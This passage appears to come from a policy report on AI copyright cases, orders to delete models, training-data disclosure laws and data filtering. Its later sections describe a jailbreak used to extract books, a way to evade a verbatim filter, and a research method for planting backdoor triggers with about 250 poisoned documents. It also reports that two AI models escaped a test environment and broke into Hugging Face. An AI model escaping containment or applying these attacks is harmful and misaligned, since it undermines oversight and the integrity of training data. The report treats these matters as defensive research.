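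The lyrics case has since reached the fair use stage. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which types of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Remarks at a hearing are weak evidence of how a judge will rule, but these suggest that the model's output may matter as much as its training.

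### The New York litigation against OpenAI

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Stein, who dismissed the robots.txt claim. He is handling a group of lawsuits by news organisations and book authors against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the one *The New York Times* filed in December 2023. By November 2026 the news publishers were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

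On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts are undisputed. OpenAI relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The *Times* replies that the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books, whereas ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot compete with its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. It also wants Stein to apply Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent, which binds him, rather than two trial rulings from California.

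The parties disagree about how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in every 830,000 conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The *Times* obtained those logs through discovery, although OpenAI objected that they were its users' private conversations. The count is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to copy out articles, but weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT replaces them, because a reader who gets an accurate summary may not need the article.

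In its motion against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) argued that neither dilution nor lost licence fees can legally count as market harm. If Stein agrees, the authors will lose their two broadest theories without a trial. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company's own account, records that Stein dismissed some of the publishers' claims on August 6. The publishers withdrew a study in October after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had not disclosed funding it.

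The publishers filed their opposition in late October. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they accused the technology companies of wanting to copy entire articles freely. On October 30 OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that supported its position, by groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge and the American Library Association. It left out a brief that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had asked to file the day before in support of neither side. Wikimedia thinks the training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT probably infringes when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. Stein could adopt this position without contradicting *Bartz*. That would put a price on one feature of a chatbot without restricting the model itself.

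Stein had not ruled on fair use by early November. Axios expected his decision within months, with a possible trial in 2027.

The potential damages are larger than in *Bartz*. For 10.8 million works, they would be $8.1 billion at $750 per work and $1.62 trillion at $150,000 per work. The number of works counted may be lower, however, because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. OpenAI could argue that a day's newspaper is a single compilation, and the publishers could reply that they also sell each article separately online.

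### The Justice Department's intervention

On September 1, 2026, the Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the New York litigation. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that it appeared to be the government's first in the AI training cases. Federal law lets the Justice Department file such a brief without the judge's permission, but the judge does not have to follow it.

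The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) opens with policy arguments. The Department argues that the military and intelligence agencies need advanced AI, and that rules making AI harder to develop would help foreign rivals who don't follow them. It adds that licence fees would harm competition, because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and that much of the money would go to old media companies with large archives.

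The *Bartz* figures give the competition argument some support, since Anthropic could pay an amount that would destroy a smaller company. The security argument is less convincing. The Department relies partly on a government warning about failing to adopt AI, not about the cost of training data. It also takes no position on whether a licensing system would work, and admits that publishers have sold licences to developers. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria had already called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He thought companies that expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it would find a way to pay copyright holders.

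The Department asks Stein to judge training separately from how the data was acquired and what the model outputs. It argues that training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot substitute for an article. As IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* notes, the Department took no position on how developers acquire and store their data, so its statement would not have helped Anthropic defend its pirated library.

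The Department also attacks Chhabria's dilution theory. In the full text that The Intercept published as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), it notes that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that, under the dilution theory, she would have owed him money for every book she later published. The example is effective against the idea that learning from a writer creates a debt, but it does not answer Chhabria's point about scale, since Didion could not write novels nearly as fast as an AI model can.

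In a footnote to the statement, the Department argues that if OpenAI is liable, the remedy should go no further than the plaintiffs need. In its view, a small number of outputs that reproduce articles could not justify an order restricting training. So even if the publishers win on their output claims, the federal government would probably oppose any order that slows training of the next model.

### The Copyright Office's different view

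The Copyright Office had reached a different conclusion in May 2025, in an advance version of its report on generative AI training. It found that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought that a company went beyond established limits if it used vast numbers of copyrighted works to produce competing material for sale, especially if it got the works illegally. The Office accepted market dilution as a relevant harm, though it admitted that no court had yet applied the theory this way. It preferred to let licensing markets develop without government intervention.

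Within days of the report, President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who had refused the safety researchers' exemption in 2024. She was still challenging her removal when the Justice Department told Judge Stein that her reasoning on dilution was "threadbare" and that he owed it no deference after *Loper Bright*. The Department is right about deference, but the same principle weakens the Copyright Office's 2024 opinion on jailbreaks, which had helped safety researchers.

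### How scholars and rights holders replied

Sag agrees with most of the Department's statement, and his brief is among the 20 that OpenAI quoted. But he thinks the Department separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with the same characters and plots. He argues that it would be artificial to ignore that output when judging the copying that made it possible. He would analyse the two uses separately but let evidence about output influence the ruling on training. His approach is more persuasive than the Department's rule, because a developer's purpose is easier to judge from what its product ordinarily does.

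He also doubts that a court would openly rely on national security to interpret the Copyright Act, though he would not be surprised if it influenced judges "below the surface". The Department insists in its own brief that rewriting copyright for a new technology is a job for elected representatives, which is an objection to courts using national security in this way.

Ross had already made the security argument in its appeal, as Lidgett (2026) reported in March in *ROSS Says Anthropic Case Supports 3rd Circ. IP Appeal*. It then drew the Third Circuit's attention to the Department's statement. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters four weeks after the Department filed the statement. The ruling did not directly reject the statement, which concerned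 large language models, but it shows that government support does not decide these cases.

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government has a stronger option than filing briefs. If a company infringes copyright while working for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the United States, and only for money. The Department told Stein that it was not claiming to have authorised any of OpenAI's copying, but a future administration that regarded a training run as a national security project could try to authorise the copying in advance. If the courts accepted that the company was acting for the government, copyright owners could not stop the run, and the Treasury would pay any damages.

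## Orders to delete training data or whole models

A company that pays damages can keep running its model, but a judge or regulator can also order it to stop using the model or destroy it, which is the strongest remedy any of these older laws offers. A *model deletion order*, which American lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is a legal order to destroy a trained model because of how its developer obtained the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several, none against a frontier developer. The closest equivalent against a frontier model is a Munich ruling that forbids OpenAI from keeping the lyrics of nine songs in its models.

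### What American copyright law lets a judge destroy

Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act, a judge may, while a case is pending, impound copies that the copyright owner claims are illegal, along with the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that can reproduce them (Justia, *Remedies for infringement*, 2024). At the end of the case, the judge may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the illegal copies and the articles for reproducing them (FindLaw, *Remedies for infringement*).

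Congress wrote Section 503 of the Copyright Act with printing plates and master tapes in mind, but its wording gives a plaintiff two ways to seek an order to destroy a model. One is to show that the model is a copy, which the Act defines as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The other is to argue that the model is like a printing plate, an article that can produce infringing copies even if it isn't one. Both require a finding of infringement, so a court can't order destruction under Section 503 if the developer wins on fair use.

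In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work. Judge Stein would have to rule for the newspaper on infringement before he considered this remedy, and even then he could refuse, because under the statute a judge "may" order destruction. According to legislative notes reprinted by PolicyRisk, Congress chose flexible wording so that a judge could instead have illegal articles sold or handed to the plaintiff, to "avoid needless waste". A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, mostly from material that belongs to other people, is an obvious candidate for that flexibility.

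### How much text models memorise

Whether a model is a copy depends partly on what its weights contain. Measurements support neither the description copyright owners tend to give, that a model is a compressed archive of its training data, nor the developers' claim that it learns only statistical patterns.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers moved through each book a few characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens instead of generating the text repeatedly.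 The test is strict, because a model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99% on average to have an even chance of getting all 50 right.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the exception for a few famous ones. Given only the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, it could generate nearly the whole book. It had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens for 42% of the novel, against about 4% for a similar-sized Llama model from 2023. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, Llama 3.1 70B's figure was 0.13%. So the same model might count as a copy of J. K. Rowling's book but not of Kadrey's, which makes it hard for one author to seek the model's destruction on behalf of thousands of others.

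Commercial chatbots have filters and training that discourage them from reciting books, but the models can still contain the text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages from four commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the first Harry Potter novel when simply asked, and reproduced 77% and 70% of it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced some whole books almost word for word, but only after a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after about 4%. These figures are lower limits on how much the models memorised, because a model may have memorised a book that it does not recite.

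### London: a model that contains no copy

Two European courts ruled on whether a model is a copy within a week of each other in November 2025, and reached opposite results.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, had accused Stability of training it on Getty's pictures, but dropped that claim at the end of the trial because the evidence showed that the training took place outside the United Kingdom. Getty then relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy", meaning an article that would have infringed copyright if it had been made in Britain. It argued that making the model's weights had involved copying its pictures, so the weights were infringing copies even if no picture remained in them.

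Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted half of this. According to her judgment on the National Archives website, the 1988 Act can cover an intangible article, such as a file in cloud storage, because courts should generally read a statute in light of later technology. But she held that an article must contain a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. She relied on a 2004 case about a games console's memory chip, which was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second when it held Sony's code. In her view, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures.

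The technical evidence was largely undisputed. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The weights are too small to store every picture but could store a few, and the experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. Getty did not claim that this happened with any of its own pictures, so the ruling leaves room for a claimant who can prove that a model memorised a particular work.

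The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, describing the question in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) as one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory for Getty might change little for hosted models. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that only the downloadable weights enter the UK. People who use the model through a website are using a server abroad, so Stability could avoid the problem by offering only hosted access.

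### Munich: lyrics inside the weights

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine songs, including "Atemlos" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". Its lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and how the chorus went. ChatGPT answered with recognisable versions of the lyrics, some with mistakes. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data.

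The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), or "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model". The judges held that a model that has memorised a lyric contains a copy of it, even though the words are spread across its parameters and nobody can locate them. The court applied German law's exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) to the copies a developer makes while assembling a training set, but not to a copy that stays in the finished model.

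The judges also held OpenAI rather than the user responsible for the answers, because the questions were so simple. They left open whether the result would differ if a user provoked the output. A jailbreak like the one that worked on Claude might therefore prove that a book is in the weights without making the developer liable for the model's reciting it.

The London and Munich rulings differ partly because the parties tried to prove different things. Getty did not claim that its pictures were in the model, while GEMA proved that its lyrics were. The Munich court has the better answer for works that a model reproduces on request, because it makes little difference to a songwriter whether the model stores the lyrics as text or as numbers.

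The court did not order OpenAI to destroy anything. It prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its language models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from giving them out in answers. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it earned from the infringements, so that GEMA can calculate damages.

In practice, the first prohibition is hard to obey without replacing the models. The court refused OpenAI's request for a grace period. German copyright law lets some infringers who were not at fault pay compensation instead of stopping, but the court found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. An American judge could have awarded money and let OpenAI keep using the models.

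GEMA could enforce each prohibition before any appeal if it deposited €200,000 as security in case it later lost. OpenAI wanted GEMA to deposit much more, to cover about 18 months of lost profits from switching off the models. The judges replied that OpenAI could limit its losses by training a new model, which it had said took six months. They also found its profit figures too vague to use.

### The appeals and a second Munich order

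The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. HLC's tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court and summarises the order as a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. If that summary is right, OpenAI could meet part of the order by moving its servers, but it would still have to keep the lyrics out of its answers to German users.

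The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the same Munich judges were also hearing GEMA's claim against the music generator Suno. On July 31, 2026, the Munich court (LG München I, 2026) ordered the developer of a music-generating model not to copy five compositions and the chorus of a sixth. The order covers copying in the United States to train a model. Getty had given up its training claim because the training took place abroad. If this order survives an appeal, developers will get less protection from moving a training run out of Europe.

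The European Union's highest court may settle some of this first. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, an adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

### What Anthropic agreed to destroy

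The *Bartz* settlement is the best-known case of a frontier developer agreeing to destroy data. Anthropic promised to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies it had made from them, except for anything the law required it to preserve. The deadline was 30 days after final judgment.

The settlement did not affect the Claude models, because Judge Alsup's fair use ruling gave the authors no basis for an order to destroy the models. Destroying the files later did not change the models either, because a trained model does not need its training data.

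### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models under consumer protection and children's privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts when a company deceives people or treats them unfairly, and most companies settle. Its first order to delete algorithms came in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms derived from that data.

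Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, was the first company to have to delete its facial recognition models under an FTC settlement. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In the 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the models it had developed with its users' photos.

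In 2022 Kurbo and its parent company, formerly known as Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the algorithms they had built from the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also had to delete the system's images and any algorithms derived from them.

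These orders show that an American regulator can get a company to give up a model as well as the data behind it. But no judge decided in these cases whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it, because Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the FTC's complaint, and the other companies settled. The models were also narrow, and the companies could do without them. A frontier developer would have strong reason to litigate, and after *Loper Bright* it could expect less deference from courts to the FTC's view of its own powers.

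In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order did not involve deletion, but the decision makes a deletion order against a leading American laboratory less likely while the policy lasts.

### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

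European data protection authorities can limit or ban the processing of personal data without first going to court. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, but GPT-4 stayed in use everywhere else. It restored access on April 28 after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

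The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The four-week interruption therefore affected the company more than the fine did.

On January 30, 2025, the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator, in reply to its questions, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so people in Italy could still run a copy without sending data to China.

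The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, wrote in December 2024 that an authority could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Neither Italian order required a company to erase a model.

### Deletion as a safety control

Of the remedies in these laws, a deletion order looks closest to what a safety regulator would want, because it can take a model out of use. But developers can replace models faster than courts decide cases. Getty sent its letter of claim in January 2023, and by the time the judge granted permission to appeal almost three years later, Stability had retired every version in dispute. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the Munich judgment. Impounding a model during a lawsuit would be faster, but a judge would have to shut down a service used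 by very many people before deciding whether the developer had done anything wrong.

A developer can also comply by retraining without the disputed works and end up with an equally dangerous model. Leaving out nine German songs, for example, would not reduce a model's ability to find software flaws. Retraining might take six months, by OpenAI's estimate. That delay could have some safety value if others used it to prepare, but copyright law does not require the developer to do anything about safety in the meantime.

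Measures short of deleting a model may not satisfy a court. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI might comply with the ruling through filters, licences or changes to later models. A filter would help with the order against giving out lyrics, but it would leave the copy in the weights, which the ruling also prohibits. Filters can also be bypassed. In 2023, Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every word-for-word match, then got around it by asking for the text in a slightly altered style.

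*Unlearning* tries to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, but its results are fragile. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models treated with some of the standard methods kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Compressing the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. A judge who accepted unlearning as compliance with a deletion order would need an expert to test the model in more than one form. Safety researchers who want to remove knowledge about weapons face the same problem.

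No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An injunction binds the defendant, so a judge could make the developer take down its files, but every earlier download is a complete working model. Smith found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions. Anyone can also download Llama 3.1 70B, for which there is some of the strongest evidence that a model contains whole books, so a destruction order against Meta would not affect copies that others already have.

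## What disclosure rules make developers reveal, and what that tells anyone about safety

An author who wants damages for AI training, or an order to destroy a model, must first show that the developer used her work. Developers rarely disclose this voluntarily, but the European Union and California now require them to publish summaries of their training data, and federal and California lawmakers have proposed giving copyright owners more information. Legislators designed these rules for copyright owners and consumers. The summaries describe broad categories of sources, which helps copyright owners a little and safety evaluators hardly at all.

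Lawsuits and share sales also force companies to reveal information. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had reached one of its own safety thresholds, it reported the decision in a document for prospective shareholders.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(c) | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | A policy for obeying EU copyright law | The EU's AI Office, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
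| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | The same developers | A summary of training content | The public | The same |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Twelve topics about their datasets | The public | None of its own, but probably up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| TRAIN Act (a bill in Congress) | Developers of generative AI | Records that identify an owner's works | The copyright owner | A presumption that the developer copied the work |
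| Discovery in US lawsuits | The parties | Evidence relevant to the claims | The other side, often under seal | Court sanctions |
| US Securities Act | Companies selling shares to the public | Important facts, including risks | Investors and the public | Damages for investors who lose money |

### Europe's copyright policy and public summary

The AI Act has separate safety duties for the most advanced models, but Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. EU law lets developers mine works for data if they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved that right. Article 53(1)(c) therefore requires developers to have a policy for detecting and respecting those reservations. An introductory note to the Act extends this duty to models trained outside Europe. Such notes are not binding by themselves, but this one addresses the territorial gap that defeated Getty's training claim in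 London.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt and not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the United States, Judge Stein held that ignoring robots.txt was not circumvention.

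Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the content a developer used for training, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets the form. The developer must describe its public and private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data (generated by other AI models). Pinsent Masons explains that the developer must also list the websites that supplied the most data. For a large company, these are the top 10% of internet domains by amount of data scraped.

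The template doesn't require developers to list individual works, and they report the size of their data in wide bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. It also requires less information about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Developers must post the summary on their website, and wherever else they distribute the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market.

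### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU postponed some of the AI Act but not these duties. Its amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

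Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that the Commission will not check which works went into a model, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its panel of independent scientists. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began.

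On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose the greatest risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a shift from a very cooperative approach to one in which the office expects developers to have prepared. He has seen the change at first hand as a lawyer for developers.

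The early results are poor. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found, mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers cannot look up which pages they used. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

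The lab campaigns for openness and set its own grading scale, so its grades matter less than the omissions it found, which anyone can check against the template. Its count of missing summaries is less certain because, as the auditors concede, OpenAI might not owe a summary for Sol if Sol is built on Luna.

The Commission would not have learned about the year's most serious incident from even a perfect summary. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

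### California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and its first deadline was January 1, 2026. Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets before offering it to Californians. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It has no exemption for small companies, but it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

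*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also disclose whether they bought the data, when they collected it, how and why they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data.

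The law sets no penalty. Analysts for the state legislature expected it to be enforced under California's unfair competition law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. A small fine for each violation would not trouble a frontier developer, but an order to publish a fuller summary might.

### What OpenAI's summary tells a reader

OpenAI's California summary covers its systems as a group. According to Popular AI, OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. A novelist who reads the summary can tell that her book could be in the data, but not whether it is or which model was trained on it.

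A safety evaluator would come to the same page with different questions.

| What a safety evaluator would ask | What OpenAI's summary offers |
|---|---|
| What data went into this particular model? | Broad sources for its systems as a group |
| How much text about weapons or hacking did the developer remove, and how much did its filter miss? | No figures of this kind |
| Did questions from safety tests get into the training data? | Categories too broad to tell |
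| Could an outsider have planted documents in the data? | Confirmation that OpenAI uses public material, so in principle yes |
| Did the model learn from another model's output, and whose? | Confirmation that OpenAI uses synthetic data |

OpenAI may well know the answers. California doesn't require it to publish them, because the legislature wanted to help consumers compare products.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

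Training data affects how dangerous a model can become. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model that never reads about biological threats stays ignorant of them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on an unfiltered collection of about 550 billion tokens and others on a filtered version. Their filter flagged documents based on technical terms linked to biological threats, and a small language model then decided which of those documents to drop. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing power.

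The researchers then attacked the finished models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. This resistance matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer's outer safeguards do not protect them.

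The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with web access could look up what its developer had filtered out. The models they tested were also far smaller than frontier models.

Anthropic published a weaker result that same month, August 2025. Its filter cut a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33%, measured against random guessing. A later experiment eased the worry about size, because filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

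Training text also seems to influence how a model behaves. When Tice and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, their models' rate of choosing misaligned actions in tests fell from 45% to 9%. An evaluator would therefore want to know what a developer's data contains about AI as well as about viruses.

### Planting documents in the training data

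Someone who can publish on the web can try to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user types a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as the training data grows. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack.

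Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random words. Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents did not reliably make the models answer the trigger with gibberish, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

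Gibberish is a mild harm, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or worse behaviour. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later refining stage to make models obey harmful requests. Further training can largely remove such a backdoor, but this is easiest if the developer already knows the trigger.

Getting documents into training data can be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that popular image datasets, like the YouTube datasets in the Section 1201 suits, were only lists of links, and that some of the linked domains had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images that anyone using two of these datasets would download. The researchers recommended publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that downloaders could detect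 a swap. This is the most useful form of data provenance for safety, although fingerprints also reject files that a website has changed innocently, for instance by resizing a picture.

### Why a record built for copyright owners would not do

A copyright owner needs to know whose work a developer used. A biology filter sorts documents by content, so O'Brien's team didn't need to know who wrote them. An evaluator can learn very little from the name of a journal's website, because the same journal publishes harmless and dangerous papers. Much hazardous science is also free to copy, so a record limited to works whose owners might object would leave it out.

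The European list of websites is even less useful against poisoning. It names the tenth of domains that supplied the most text, and an attacker who needs only 250 pages would put them on small, obscure sites that the list leaves out.

To support both uses, a developer would have to record each document's address, the time of collection, its fingerprint, the filter's score and the models that trained on it. An evaluator could then inspect a sample of what the filter let through. After an incident, investigators could search for the trigger and trace the pages that contained it. The record would not help anyone find a poisoned page in advance, because nobody would know what to search for. The record would be very large, but the developer has to process every document anyway.

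Publishing such a record would be a mistake. A list of the biology papers a developer removed would show a would-be attacker what to read, and an exact list of crawled sites would show someone where to plant documents. The AI Act already has a more suitable channel. Developers must keep a technical file on what type of data they used, where it came from and how they selected it, and the AI Office can demand to see it. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this file unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. This exemption covers many of the downloadable models for which filtering would matter most.

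### Bills that would open training records

The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let copyright owners subpoena AI developers without filing a lawsuit. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could ask a court clerk to order the developer to hand over copies of the work or records that identify it. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work. Senator Peter Welch first introduced the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it with senators from both parties in July 2025. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

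California's AB 412, which lawmakers were considering for a second year in June 2026, would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of EFF objects in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that much of this information does not exist and nobody can realistically obtain it. He is right that developers can't realistically compile a complete list, because most web pages are copyrighted from the moment someone writes them and few name an owner.

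Searching for a work that the owner supplies is much easier, and the TRAIN Act calls for little more than that. News publishers suing OpenAI allege that the company had already searched its training data for their journalism while telling the court that it couldn't do so. If they are right, a frontier developer can answer this sort of request.

Neither bill would help a safety evaluator, who has no copyright to assert. For example, a virologist could find out that a model had trained on their paper, but a biosecurity researcher could not get the same information.

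### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on December 29, 2025 to block AB 2013. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, and argued that even a partial account of its data sources would show rivals what to collect. It also claims that the law takes its property without compensation, is too vague, and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to describe its data.

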